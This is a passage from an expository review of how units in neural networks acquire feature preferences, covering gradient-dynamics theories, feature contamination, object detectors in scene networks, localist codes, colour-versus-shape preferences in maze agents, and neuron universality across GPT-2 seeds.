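But the units in the revised theory are still independent, and the feedback acts through the inputs. The match is therefore evidence that networks concentrate their weights on useful inputs in a self-reinforcing way, but not that successful units limit what the others learn by shrinking the residual. The theory also describes the state of a network after long training with added noise, not how the network reached that state.

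### Specialisation without competition

Abedsoltan and colleagues show that units can acquire separate features before they affect one another. Their theorem covers a ReLU network that starts with very small random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, and is trained on data in overlapping clusters. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the residual is nearly the same as the target and changes little as any one unit learns. Each unit therefore turns independently towards a direction whose activations correlate with the target.

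Each unit settles on one cluster for a reason similar to the one behind growth at the rate m². The correlation is a sum of cubic terms, one for each cluster. In a simplified case with two clusters, a unit has a fixed total weight length of 1, and the cubes of its alignments with the clusters are added up. The sum is 1 if the unit aligns fully with one cluster, but only 0.71 if it aligns equally with both, at 0.71 each. For a unit that starts between the two clusters, moving towards one of them therefore increases this sum. If the terms were squares, both arrangements would give 1 and nothing would push the unit to specialise.

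Because each unit's cluster is random, covering all the clusters takes more units than there are clusters. The theorem's bound implies that 196 units are enough to cover 25 clusters with at least 99% probability.

In this limit every unit specialises, but in the experiment only 16% of the active ReLU units aligned closely with a single cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained networks on the same data with GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU units. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU pass one of two weighted sums of the input through a nonlinear function and multiply the result by the other sum.

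| Kind of unit | Active units, out of 4,096 | Share specialised | Number specialised | Specialised units with over half their squared activation from their own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 609 | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 335 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 180 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 144 | 72% |

The shares are misleading on their own. GELU has the highest share of specialised units but only about half as many as ReLU, because far fewer of its units are active. More than half of the specialised GELU units also get most of their squared activation from clusters other than their own, so aligned weights don't guarantee a selective response. The shape of a unit's response function has a large effect on both weight alignment and response selectivity, and knowing that gradients decide what each unit responds to is not enough to predict how large.

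### What happens after the first features appear

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into a period in which units learn independently and a later one in which they interact. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gives correct answers to new ones. Tian's main task is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number M.

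In Tian's account, the output layer first fits the training examples using the hidden units' random responses. The remaining error signal then moves each unit's weights towards its own peak, where the unit's activations relate as closely as possible to the right answers. For units that square their input, he proves that every peak is a wave of a single frequency over the numbers. When M is odd, all the peaks are equally high, so a unit's starting weights, rather than the data, determine which frequency it learns.

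Weight decay has a different role here than in the account by Göring and colleagues, where it shrinks the units that have fallen behind. Tian shows that, once the output layer has fitted the examples, the error signal reaching the hidden units is roughly proportional to the weight decay, as long as the weight decay is small. Without weight decay, the fit becomes exact and the hidden units receive no error signal. In his experiment with M = 71, networks with a small amount of weight decay eventually solved new examples and networks without it did not. Weight decay is not always necessary, since Tian notes reports of grokking without it when the initial learning rate is large.

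Once the units have learned something, they begin to affect each other. If two units have similar activations, the gradient pushes them apart. If the hidden layer has learned some of the frequencies, the peaks for those frequencies disappear and only the peaks for the missing ones remain. A shrinking residual therefore redirects the slower units to whatever the network still gets wrong. The parity task of Göring and colleagues has only one thing to learn, so the slower units have nothing else to learn.

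Tian also makes the growth law from the illustration into an explicit assumption. A unit starts with a small alignment α to each possible feature, and each alignment grows at the rate μα², where the constant μ differs between features. The unit ends up with the feature for which μα is largest at the start. If the starting alignments follow a certain heavy-tailed distribution with parameter a, then

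probability of learning feature i = μᵢᵃ / (sum of μᵃ over all features)

With a = 2 and two features whose constants are 1 and 0.5, a unit has an 80% chance of learning the first and a 20% chance of learning the second. More units would learn a feature whose alignment grows faster, but not all of them would. The formula quantifies the idea that more units learn stronger signals, although it depends on a distribution that Tian chose for the proof.

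In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study how groups of units become active one after another. When all the weights start very small, they stay small for a while but turn towards directions that correlate with the target. The weights of some units then grow, reducing the error until training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but some changes to the weights would still lower the error. There, the weights of the inactive units are close to zero and now turn towards directions that correlate with the remaining error. In their experiments, the weights of another group of units then grew, and the pattern repeated.

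The length of the first wait depends on the number of layers. With one hidden layer, the wait is proportional to the logarithm of one over the size of the starting weights, so making the weights 100 times smaller adds a fixed amount of time. With two hidden layers of ReLU units, the same change makes the wait about 100 times longer. In the illustration, the wait differs in the same way between proportional growth and growth at the rate m².

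Kumar and Haupt prove that the weak units turn in this way near a saddle point, under conditions on its structure and on the units. They observed, but did not prove, what happens after the network leaves the later saddle points. Their ReLU results also limit how far the two-unit illustration applies, because training often selected a direction without selecting a single unit to represent it. Early in training, several ReLU units in each layer often grew together along one shared direction, so one unit per layer could have produced the same output.

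### Equal outputs, unequal futures

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest test of the gradient view. Multiplying a ReLU unit's outgoing weight by a positive number and dividing its incoming weights by the same number doesn't change the unit's contribution to the output. It does change how the unit trains, because the size of the update to the incoming weights depends on the outgoing weight.

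Wang starts eight units in the same direction, each supplying an eighth of the initial output. The target is the output of a single ReLU unit pointing in a somewhat different direction. In one network, all eight units have the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights. They remain identical throughout training, turn together towards the target unit's direction, and each supply an eighth of the final output.

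In the other network, one unit has an outgoing weight of about 5.66 and incoming weights with a length of about 0.022. The other seven have these two values swapped. The product of the two values is 1/8 for every unit, so the network's outputs are unchanged. How fast a unit's direction turns depends on its outgoing weight divided by the length of its incoming weights. This ratio is 256 for the single unit and 1/256 for the others, so the single unit initially turns about 65,000 times as fast. It reaches the target direction and eventually produces the entire output, while the contributions of the other seven fall to zero. Both networks finish with the same outputs.

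Wang proves that the other seven units don't slowly turn and eventually share the feature, which the fast unit's speed alone would not rule out. As the fast unit fits the target, the residual falls so quickly that the others can turn only a tiny amount further in total. Göring and colleagues proposed this shared-residual step as a hypothesis, and Wang proves it here.

The proof relies on strong assumptions: the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, the data is unlimited, there is only one feature to learn, the starting direction is within 60 degrees of the target, and the imbalance is large. Wang shows that the result also holds for gradient descent with small steps, and that the early selection still occurs when the units start out slightly different. In experiments with two features and units that did not start as copies of each other, changing only the scales also changed which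 unit learned which feature.

A researcher who measured preference by the size of a response would rank the only useful unit in this example last. After training, the other seven units have lost their outgoing weights and no longer contribute, but their incoming weights still have a length of about 5.66 and point almost exactly where they started. The unit that learned the feature has an outgoing weight of about 5.66, but its incoming weights have a length of only about 0.18. For comparable inputs, the seven unused units are therefore about 32 times as active as the useful one.

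### Where the theories agree

In all of these accounts, small differences in the starting weights can have lasting effects, and the gradient towards a feature weakens once the network has learned it. They differ on whether units have to compete to specialise. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that units can specialise while they are effectively independent, and units can also do so in Tian's independent period. In Wang's example, competition determines whether the slower units keep any role. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. When there are many features to learn, units can learn different ones without interfering with each other, but when there is only one, the first unit to learn it removes the error that the others would have learned from.

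These results don't show how common the process is in the image networks discussed so far. Zhao and colleagues study linear networks, and the main proofs of Göring, Tian, Wang and Abedsoltan and their colleagues concern a single hidden layer. The targets are parities, modular sums, one artificial unit, or clusters of random points. Kumar and Haupt treat deeper networks, but only near particular saddle points. Most of the proofs also rely on very small or very unequal starting weights. At the other extreme are the infinitely wide networks of the kernel account, in which individual units hardly change. The theories of both Göring and colleagues and Tian reduce to that case as width increases under the usual scaling. An ordinary image network lies somewhere between the two extremes, but these results don't determine where.

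### Features that are no use to the network

*Feature contamination*, a 2024 paper, argues that gradients also make units respond to features that do not help with the task. Its theory concerns a ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes. "Core" features determine the class, while "background" features vary independently of it and so do not help predict it. Units acquire weights on the background features as well as the core ones.

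The cause is that trained units tend to be on for one class and off for the other. Suppose there are 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of cats, and the amount of grass in the picture averages 0.5 for both. A unit with a positive outgoing weight is on for 90 of the dogs and 10 of the cats. Dogs push its weights up and cats push them down, and while the error is equally large for every picture, the net push on its grass weight is proportional to

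90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40

The unit starts to respond to grass even though grass does not predict the class. A linear unit learns from all 200 pictures, so the net push on its grass weight is 100 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 0. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, linear networks acquire almost no background weight in this way.

This qualifies the earlier point about signal strength. Updates from a strong but irrelevant signal cancel if the unit is on equally often for both classes, but training tends to make the unit come on more often for one class than the other. The effect also depends on the background having a nonzero average. If grass values were negative as often as positive, the pushes in the formula would cancel among the dogs alone. A background feature that is nearly always present acts somewhat like the constant input behind the bias, and gains weight for a similar reason.

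During training, the grass weight does no harm. The core features determine which units are on, and grass makes those units more active, which strengthens the correct answer. The weight becomes a problem when the background changes. Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a unit's activation and the background normally adds 0.6, for a total of 1.6. With the opposite background value, the activation falls to 0.4. In the paper's model, the error stays low on inputs like those in training but is high on inputs with reversed backgrounds, even though the core features are the same.

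The theory covers only two classes and keeps the outgoing weights fixed during training. The paper's simulations produced the same effect with other kinds of unit, with optimisers that adapt their step sizes, and with less direct relations between the core features and the class.

The evidence for image networks is less direct. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce the output of CLIP's image encoder. After training, units were rarely active for most classes and frequently active for a few, and they were more selective than units in untrained networks. This confirms the condition for contamination, but not that the units acquired background features as a result. In another experiment, the researchers added red pixels, unrelated to the labels, around the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Visualisations of the trained network's features differed clearly in colour from those of a network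 trained on the original pictures. This is closer to a direct test because the features changed when the data did, but the visualisations were compared by eye. Applying the greyscale version of the colour selectivity index to the units of both networks would show how large the change was and how many units it affected.

### What the view predicts beyond "training did it"

A loose version of the gradient view fits any result. A preference for the larger of two shapes can be explained by larger gradients, and a preference for the more common shape by more of them. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the pixel counts of their features, the networks' preferences reversed, and the gradients must have changed too. Such results fit the gradient view but don't support it over the signal-strength view, because the change began in the data and only reached the units through the gradients.

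This view differs from the other explanations when the data stay the same and only the updates change. Wang's two networks have the same inputs, target and initial outputs, so neither signal strength nor image statistics can explain why one network shares the feature among its units and the other does not. Average activity does not explain the difference either. All eight units are on for exactly the same inputs, and the unit that takes over the feature starts with activations 256 times smaller than the rest. If higher mean activation gave a unit a decisive advantage in training, that unit should have been the last to take over the feature.

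Tian reports similar comparisons on modular addition. With M = 127 and 20% of the possible pairs as training data, units trained at either of two low learning rates learned wave-like features that also work for new pairs, while units trained at a higher rate memorised examples. The optimiser can also affect what units learn. Tian analyses Muon, which evens out the sizes of a weight update's components and so gives more weight to directions that few units have taken. If units learned ten equally strong features independently, it would take about 29 units on average for every feature to be learned by at least one. By Tian's formula, again with a = 2, Muon reduces this to about 15 when the units train one after another.

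Feature contamination also predicts that units active mainly for one class should come to respond to a feature that does not predict the class, while linear units should not. An explanation based on usefulness predicts that neither kind of unit will respond to the feature, and one based on signal strength gives no reason to expect the two kinds to differ.

This view cannot explain how some preferences arose, because gradients did not produce them. Harris and colleagues found units tuned to particular hues before any training, and Jang and colleagues found units tuned to number in a network whose filters they had scrambled. At most, gradients can explain why later training kept, strengthened or removed these preferences.

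Although starting weights matter, it is difficult in practice to predict from them what a particular unit will learn. Wang could do so because one unit was designed to have a very large advantage. In an ordinary network, thousands of units have small, overlapping advantages, and each layer's inputs change while it learns.

Wang's manipulation would still work as a test there. In an image network with ReLU units and no batch normalization, one could multiply the outgoing weights of a few filters by ten and divide their incoming weights and biases by ten, which would leave the network's initial outputs unchanged. Training the original and rescaled networks on the same pictures in the same order, over many pairs of runs, would show whether the rescaled filters learn different features from their unscaled counterparts or take a larger share of the network's output. If they did neither, the amplification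 Wang describes would probably matter little in such networks, even though gradients would still have produced every weight in them.

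## Whether units follow how common a feature is or how useful it is

Suppose a network has to tell 100 photographs of bedrooms from 100 photographs of kitchens. Walls appear in 90 of the bedrooms and 90 of the kitchens, while beds appear in 80 bedrooms and no kitchens. More units should respond to walls under explanations based on the input or on average activity, because walls are more common, but more should respond to beds under the gradient explanation. If a unit is on equally often for both kinds of room, the gradient updates to its wall weights cancel, while those to its bed weights add up.

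How common a feature is and how useful it is are harder to separate than this example suggests, because an object has to be fairly common to be very useful to the task as a whole. A cot that appears in five bedrooms and no kitchens is a perfect sign of a bedroom, but it helps with only five pictures, and its net push is 5, compared with 80 for beds.

### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared the number of units that responded to each kind of object with how common and how useful that object was. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories. The labels named the scenes but not the objects in them.

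To label a unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the regions responsible. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, named the theme of the regions and marked any that did not fit. They also assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. As a check, the workers had to reject three images with strongly negative scores. The researchers kept units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, about 60% of the units in each layer. Later researchers criticised this measure of precision, the share of images that fit the theme, for ignoring weaker responses.

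The last convolutional layer had 256 units. Fifteen responded to buildings and nine to people. Six responded to lamps, each to a particular type. But 115 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that these units represent textures or parts of objects.

The researchers then used 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, which cover the same 205 categories and have every object annotated. They measured an object's frequency by counting how often it appeared in the annotations. To measure usefulness, they tested how well each kind of object could identify scenes, using the annotations alone, and counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. The number of units for each kind of object had a correlation of 0.54 with its frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness.

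Zhou and colleagues do not report the correlation between frequency and usefulness, here called ρ, but it is possible to work out how much it could matter. If all these are ordinary linear correlations over the same objects, the correlation between unit count and usefulness after allowing for frequency is

(0.84 − 0.54ρ) / √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − ρ²))

The correlation with usefulness after allowing for frequency is at least 0.76 whatever the value of ρ, so frequency can't account for the link with usefulness. Exchanging 0.84 and 0.54 in the formula gives the correlation with frequency after allowing for usefulness. This is about 0.56 if ρ is 0.3 and zero if ρ is 0.64, so usefulness could account for the whole link with frequency.

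Other properties of the objects could account for both correlations. A large object with strong contrast gives the network a strong signal. It may also be a better clue to the scene, easier for annotators to notice and easier for a worker to recognise in 60 cut-out regions, so all three counts would rise together. The labelling could also have weakened the correlation with frequency, for instance if workers classed units that respond to walls under surfaces instead of objects. The frequencies also come from the SUN photographs, not from the images used to train the network.

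Another experiment in the paper makes size a less likely explanation, at least for how the network classifies scenes. Zhou and colleagues removed annotated objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The last correctly classified version of a bedroom still contained the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. Walls usually fill much of a bedroom photograph, so size alone would not produce this result.

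In a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs. Dog breeds make up a large share of ImageNet's classes, so dogs are common in the training images and details of dogs are useful for many of the classifications. Martin raises both explanations and cites an example from networks that predict the next character of a text. Networks trained on computer code had units that responded to "if" statements, and networks trained on *War and Peace* did not. In code, "if" is a good predictor of the characters that follow. The example only suggests that usefulness matters, because the two texts also differ in how often "if" occurs.

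### A later and larger count

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human workers with a computer vision model that marks 1,825 concepts in an image. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 categories of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the network's categories. Airplanes help identify several categories it did have to learn, such as airfields, hangars and runways. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives the two groups equal weight.

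The count is biased towards common and large objects. Bau and colleagues used network dissection with its usual 4% threshold for a match, and treated a unit as active at the 1% of image positions where it responded most. An object that appears in one image in 100 and fills 3% of that image covers 0.03% of all positions. A unit active at all of those positions would still score only 0.03/1, or 3%, and would not count as a match. Objects can therefore be missing from the list because they are rare and small, even if the network has a unit for them.

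Bau and colleagues found that units important for identifying many scene categories matched concepts more closely than units important for one category or none. This fits the usefulness explanation, but an object that helps identify many kinds of scene is also likely to be common. Bau and colleagues did not compare unit counts with object frequency.

Which features are useful depends on the task. Bau and colleagues also examined a network trained without labels to generate pictures of kitchens. In one of its middle layers, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. To produce realistic kitchens, a network has to draw the things kitchens usually contain, so the common objects are also the useful ones for this task.

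### Selective units as a way to avoid ambiguous blends

A better way to separate the two explanations is to change the task while keeping the features equally common. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues did something close to this in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) and argued that selective units are useful when a network has to hold several items in memory at once.

Suppose a network represents word A by activating units 1 and 2, B by units 3 and 4, C by units 1 and 3, and D by units 2 and 4. Each word has its own pattern, but A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so the two pairs can't be distinguished. Researchers call this kind of ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. If each word has its own unit, every combination of words activates a different set of units.

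The 2014 experiments used recurrent networks, in which the hidden units receive their own previous activations along with each new input. The network received a list of three-letter words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them, in any order. Each network had 200 hidden units and trained on lists of one, three, five or seven words. Activations ranged from 0 to 1, and a unit counted as a local code for a word if its activation for that word was more than 0.5 higher than for every other word, or more than 0.5 lower than for every other word.

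Martin reports that with a vocabulary of 30 words, local codes became more common as the lists grew longer. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and overlapping input patterns, an average of 21 of the 30 words had local codes. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and no unit was a local code for a word. Some units were local codes for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter codes, while those trained on lists of three words had an average of six, and those trained on lists of five or seven had an average of 28.

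Lengthening the lists doesn't make any word more common than another, so relative frequency can't explain the increase. But with a 30-word vocabulary, it raises the share of lists containing any given word from 3% for one-word lists to 23% for seven-word lists. Since the number of training lists was the same, longer lists gave the network more practice with every word as well as more risk of ambiguity.

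In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary and kept the letters equally common. The networks had to recall lists of up to nine words in order. A network trained on 30 words could recall lists of those words but failed badly on new words made from the same letters, while one trained on 300 words did well on both. According to Martin, the network trained on 300 words had 33 local codes for letters, under a looser threshold of 0.1, and the one trained on 30 words had none.

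Each letter appeared in about a tenth of the words in both vocabularies, so letters were no more common in the networks that developed letter units. They were probably more useful with the large vocabulary, because a network can learn 30 words as wholes. The comparison is imperfect because training also lasted longer with the large vocabulary (15 million trials, compared with 3 million for the small one). The result also weakens the original argument, because the network with 30 words recalled its lists without any local codes and so must have avoided ambiguous blends in some other way.

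### An attempt to repeat the result

Martin trained five networks for each combination of vocabulary and list length, and none of the trained networks had a unit above the 0.5 threshold. With lower thresholds, list length had no significant effect on the number of selective units. The small vocabulary produced more selective units than the large one, for both letters and words, whereas the 2014 networks had letter units only with the large vocabulary.

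These networks performed at least as well as the originals. On seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, Martin's networks recalled 29% of lists completely in one experiment and 36% in another, while the 2014 networks had reached about 20% accuracy. Networks built from LSTM units, a type of recurrent unit that can store information for longer, recalled 98%. None of the LSTM networks had a unit whose activation for one word was separated from its activations for all other words by even 0.1.

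Training made little difference to selectivity. With the same large starting weights as in the 2014 study, trained networks averaged 22 word-selective units at each step of the list, and untrained networks averaged 20. The most word-selective unit in any of the experiments, with a gap of 0.498, was in an untrained network.

Martin suggests that chance could explain the effect of vocabulary size. If activations were random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a unit's highest activation would exceed its second highest by more than 0.1 in about 4% of units for a 30-word vocabulary, and in almost none for a 300-word vocabulary.

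Martin could not repeat the 2014 experiment exactly, because networks with the original optimiser and settings failed to learn. The reason for the different results remains unknown. The new experiments show that networks can do the task without local codes, but they do not establish whether ambiguity produced the local codes in the original networks.

### Regular and irregular classes

Martin also changed how useful a handwritten digit's appearance was for predicting its label. In one experiment, Martin kept the images the same but shuffled some of the ten digits together, so that each of their labels covered a mixture of digits. Selectivity, measured by maximum informedness, fell as more digits were shuffled, and the most selective units were for digits that had kept their own labels.

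Signal strength and the frequency of each shape didn't change, so they can't explain the fall in selectivity. But Martin measured selectivity for the labels, so a unit that still responded to every 3 would get a low score if the 3s were now spread over several labels. Scoring the same units against the original digits would show whether they had stopped responding to the shapes or still responded to shapes that no longer matched a single label.

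In another experiment, Martin added a fixed cue, covering 40 of the 784 pixels, to the images of two, five, eight or all ten digits. Units were more selective for the digits with a cue, and in every version average selectivity was higher than with the original images. It was highest with five cues, and Martin has no explanation for why it was lower with eight and ten. Here the input did change, because the cue added signal as well as reliably marking the class. Adding the same pixels to randomly chosen images would show how much of the effect came from the signal alone.

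### Local codes in simple feed-forward networks

The form of the answer can affect how many selective units a network learns, even when the inputs stay the same. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used artificial data with ten equally common classes. Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones. Every class had its own block of 50 positions that were always 1, and the other positions were random. A unit counted as a local code if its activations for one class were all above, or all below, those for every other class, with a gap of more than 0.05. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units met this test.

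Local codes appeared when the network's output was a pattern over 50 units, but almost disappeared when the output layer had one unit for each class. The frequency of the classes and the strength of their signals were the same in both cases. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few local codes and learns few in the hidden layer if the output layer already provides them.

High rates of dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step, increased the number of local codes. The average was 18 without dropout and 16 with 20% dropout, but 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. The researchers argue that a local code is unaffected whenever its unit stays on, and that duplicates provide further protection. This can be only part of the explanation, because if 74 local codes were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have about seven, and with 90%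 dropout all seven would be off almost half the time.

Making the blocks less reliable reduced the number of local codes. None remained when about 40% of each block had been randomly switched to 0, even though the block was still about 60% ones, compared with 33% elsewhere. This fits the usefulness explanation, but the change also weakened the signal. The measure is also strict, because a single badly degraded example can disqualify a unit that responds to the class nearly every time. This strictness also makes it hard to interpret the finding that networks had more local codes when each class had fewer examples.

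Local codes of this kind are rare in networks trained on real images. Martin looked for units that completely separated one class from the rest. Six of 3,529 units did so in networks trained on handwritten digits, and six of 1,824 in networks trained on pictures of clothing. In networks trained on Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, 67% of units did.

Gale and colleagues also predicted that local codes would be rare in the last hidden layer of deep networks, just before an output layer with one unit per class. But in Martin's networks with four hidden layers, the average gap between a class and the rest rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last. That average pools all three datasets, so the flower data may account for much of it.

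### Varying frequency and usefulness separately

A decisive test would use artificial scenes in which every object has the same size and contrast. Suppose there are two equally common types of scene and four shapes, each placed in the images independently of the others:

| Shape | In scene A | In scene B | Overall frequency | Difference between scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
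| Triangle | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Circle | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Cross | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20 points |

More units should respond to squares and triangles if units follow frequency, and to triangles and crosses if they follow usefulness. Some shapes may be easier to learn than others, so the shapes would have to rotate roles between training runs.

The triangle and the cross produce the same net push early in training, but the cross is more reliable. It always means scene A, while the triangle means scene A only 60% of the time. In another set of images, the cross could appear in 12% of A scenes and 8% of B scenes, making it as reliable as the triangle but a fifth as common. Comparing the two sets would show whether units follow a feature's total contribution to the task or its reliability when present.

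As in the prevalence experiment, each shape should appear in half of the test images, however common it was in training. The researchers should also separately report how many units respond to each shape and how strongly they respond, and compare both measures with those from untrained networks.

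## Whether the input decides the preference, or training history and chance

If the input determines which feature a network prefers, a second network trained on the same data should prefer the same feature. The second network may prefer a different one if the preference depends on the random starting weights, or on inputs that the network received only early in training. Zhou and colleagues' object counts can't settle this, because they come from one network for each set of photographs.

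Averages over many networks can also hide whether the input decides the preference. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks with different random seeds, and together they choose red over green in 50% of tests. Every network might choose each colour about half the time, or half of them might always choose red and the other half always green. The first outcome is expected if the data decide the preference and the two colours are equally strong. In the second, something other than the colours' strength must have decided each network's preference. Telling the two outcomes apart requires a separate score for each network.

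### A yellow line in a small maze

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) collected such scores for over 1,000 networks. They started from an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agent was a convolutional network that received a picture of the maze and chose a direction to move. Training increased the probability of moves that led to a reward. When a yellow gem and a red line replaced the yellow line, the agent usually went to the gem, which suggested a preference for colour over shape.

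The original mazes were not ideal for this test. In the largest ones, shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The gem and the line were also slightly different yellows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares without dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with each colour channel at either 0 or 255. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents per condition, each with its own random seed.

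They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference. They also recorded the number of steps, because a preference means little if the agent is wandering. A trained agent took about four steps on average, while a randomly moving one took 96.

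### Preferences for red and green

In mazes with textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent that simply valued colour over shape would have chosen the gem both times.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the colour channels. Yellow has no channel of its own, so on a black background the objects reach the network as follows:

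| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on green alone, it can't detect a red line on black, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. If it is offered a green line and the yellow gem, both objects have the value 255 in the green channel, and it may choose the line and appear to prefer shape. For an agent that relies on red alone, the two results are reversed.

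The channel explains why an agent ignores one of the objects, but it does not fully explain why an agent would prefer a green line to a gem that is equally bright in the green channel and also has a red signal. To make that choice, the agent must respond to shape within the channel or tend to avoid the added red.

To test the idea, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. These results concern the agents' choices, but they don't fit well with the view that the strength of the input signal decides the preference. The linear unit with two inputs always gives each input an equal share when their amplitudes are equal and the weights start at zero. This matches the agents without a strong preference, but the others fit only if small random differences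 grew during training, as they do in the theories of early amplification.

The random seed set both the starting weights and the mazes used in training, so the agents did not train on exactly the same data. The mazes seem unlikely to have favoured one channel, though, since every maze contained the same yellow line. Training several agents while varying only the starting weights, and several more while varying only the mazes, would show which mattered more.

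Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether an agent's choice between the red and green lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. A linear regression gave an R² of 0.56, or a correlation of about 0.75. Agents that preferred green to red tended to prefer the gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. However, both tests include the red line, so part of the correlation arises because an agent that ignores the red line in one test also ignores it in the other.

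The remaining 44% of the variation is too large to be sampling error, because with 1,000 mazes per test an agent's score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would not rank the gem last, so the researchers suggest that this agent had learned something about shape as well as colour.

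### Why textured backgrounds tilted the choice

With textured backgrounds, agents appeared to favour the green channel. The textures are not evenly distributed across the three channels, so an object is easier to detect in some channels than in others. Suppose a sandy background has a value of 180 in red and 100 in green. The yellow line has 255 in both, so it exceeds the background by 75 in red and 155 in green. On a black background, it exceeds the background by 255 in both channels.

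Changing the background to black made the results for the red and green lines against the yellow gem much more alike. A plain grey background also removed the asymmetry, although more agents then had trouble finding either object. This partly supports the signal-strength view, if signal strength is measured by contrast with the background rather than by raw value. Contrast seems to have shifted the proportion of agents that relied on each channel, but it did not determine any particular agent's choice, since some of those trained on textures still preferred the yellow gem to the green line.

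A weakness of the comparison is that the backgrounds changed in the tests as well as in training, so the red line may have been harder to detect during the tests. Testing the texture-trained agents on black backgrounds would separate this effect from that of training. The channels were also not perfectly matched on black backgrounds. Agents that preferred the red line were somewhat less capable than those that preferred the green one, perhaps because of the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that marks the agent's position.

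### Rare agents and an unexplained result

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each of them on 11 pairs of objects. A white line is visible in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find it. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had only one colour channel. Only one of the 512 capably and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

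The researchers estimate that such outliers occur in roughly one in 500 agents, but a single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. They also found the outliers by searching 22 measurements per agent, and a search that large usually turns up something unusual. The strong preferences themselves are unlikely to be accidents of testing, because each is based on 1,000 mazes.

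One result does not fit the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them all to behave alike. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly. The researchers have no explanation for this split, but another test offers a possible clue. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, some chose red more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line. The researchers suggest that such agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. If so, some might also avoid a yellow line because it contains green. Chance would then affect what an agent avoids as well as which channel it uses to find its goal.

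The study's main limitation is that the researchers inferred the channel from behaviour and recorded no hidden units. An agent that goes to the green line may have few units that respond to red, or it may have many such units with small weights in the layers that choose the move. Recording each layer's activations for a red line and a green line would distinguish these cases. Comparing many seeds would show whether chance affects the units themselves or only how the network uses them.

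### Whether the same units appear with another seed

For units, the clearest evidence about random seeds comes from language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2, a language model first released in 2019. The five had the same design and training data but different seeds. For each unit in the first model, the researchers searched each of the other four for the unit whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then calculated

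excess correlation = best correlation with a real unit − best correlation with a random mixture of units

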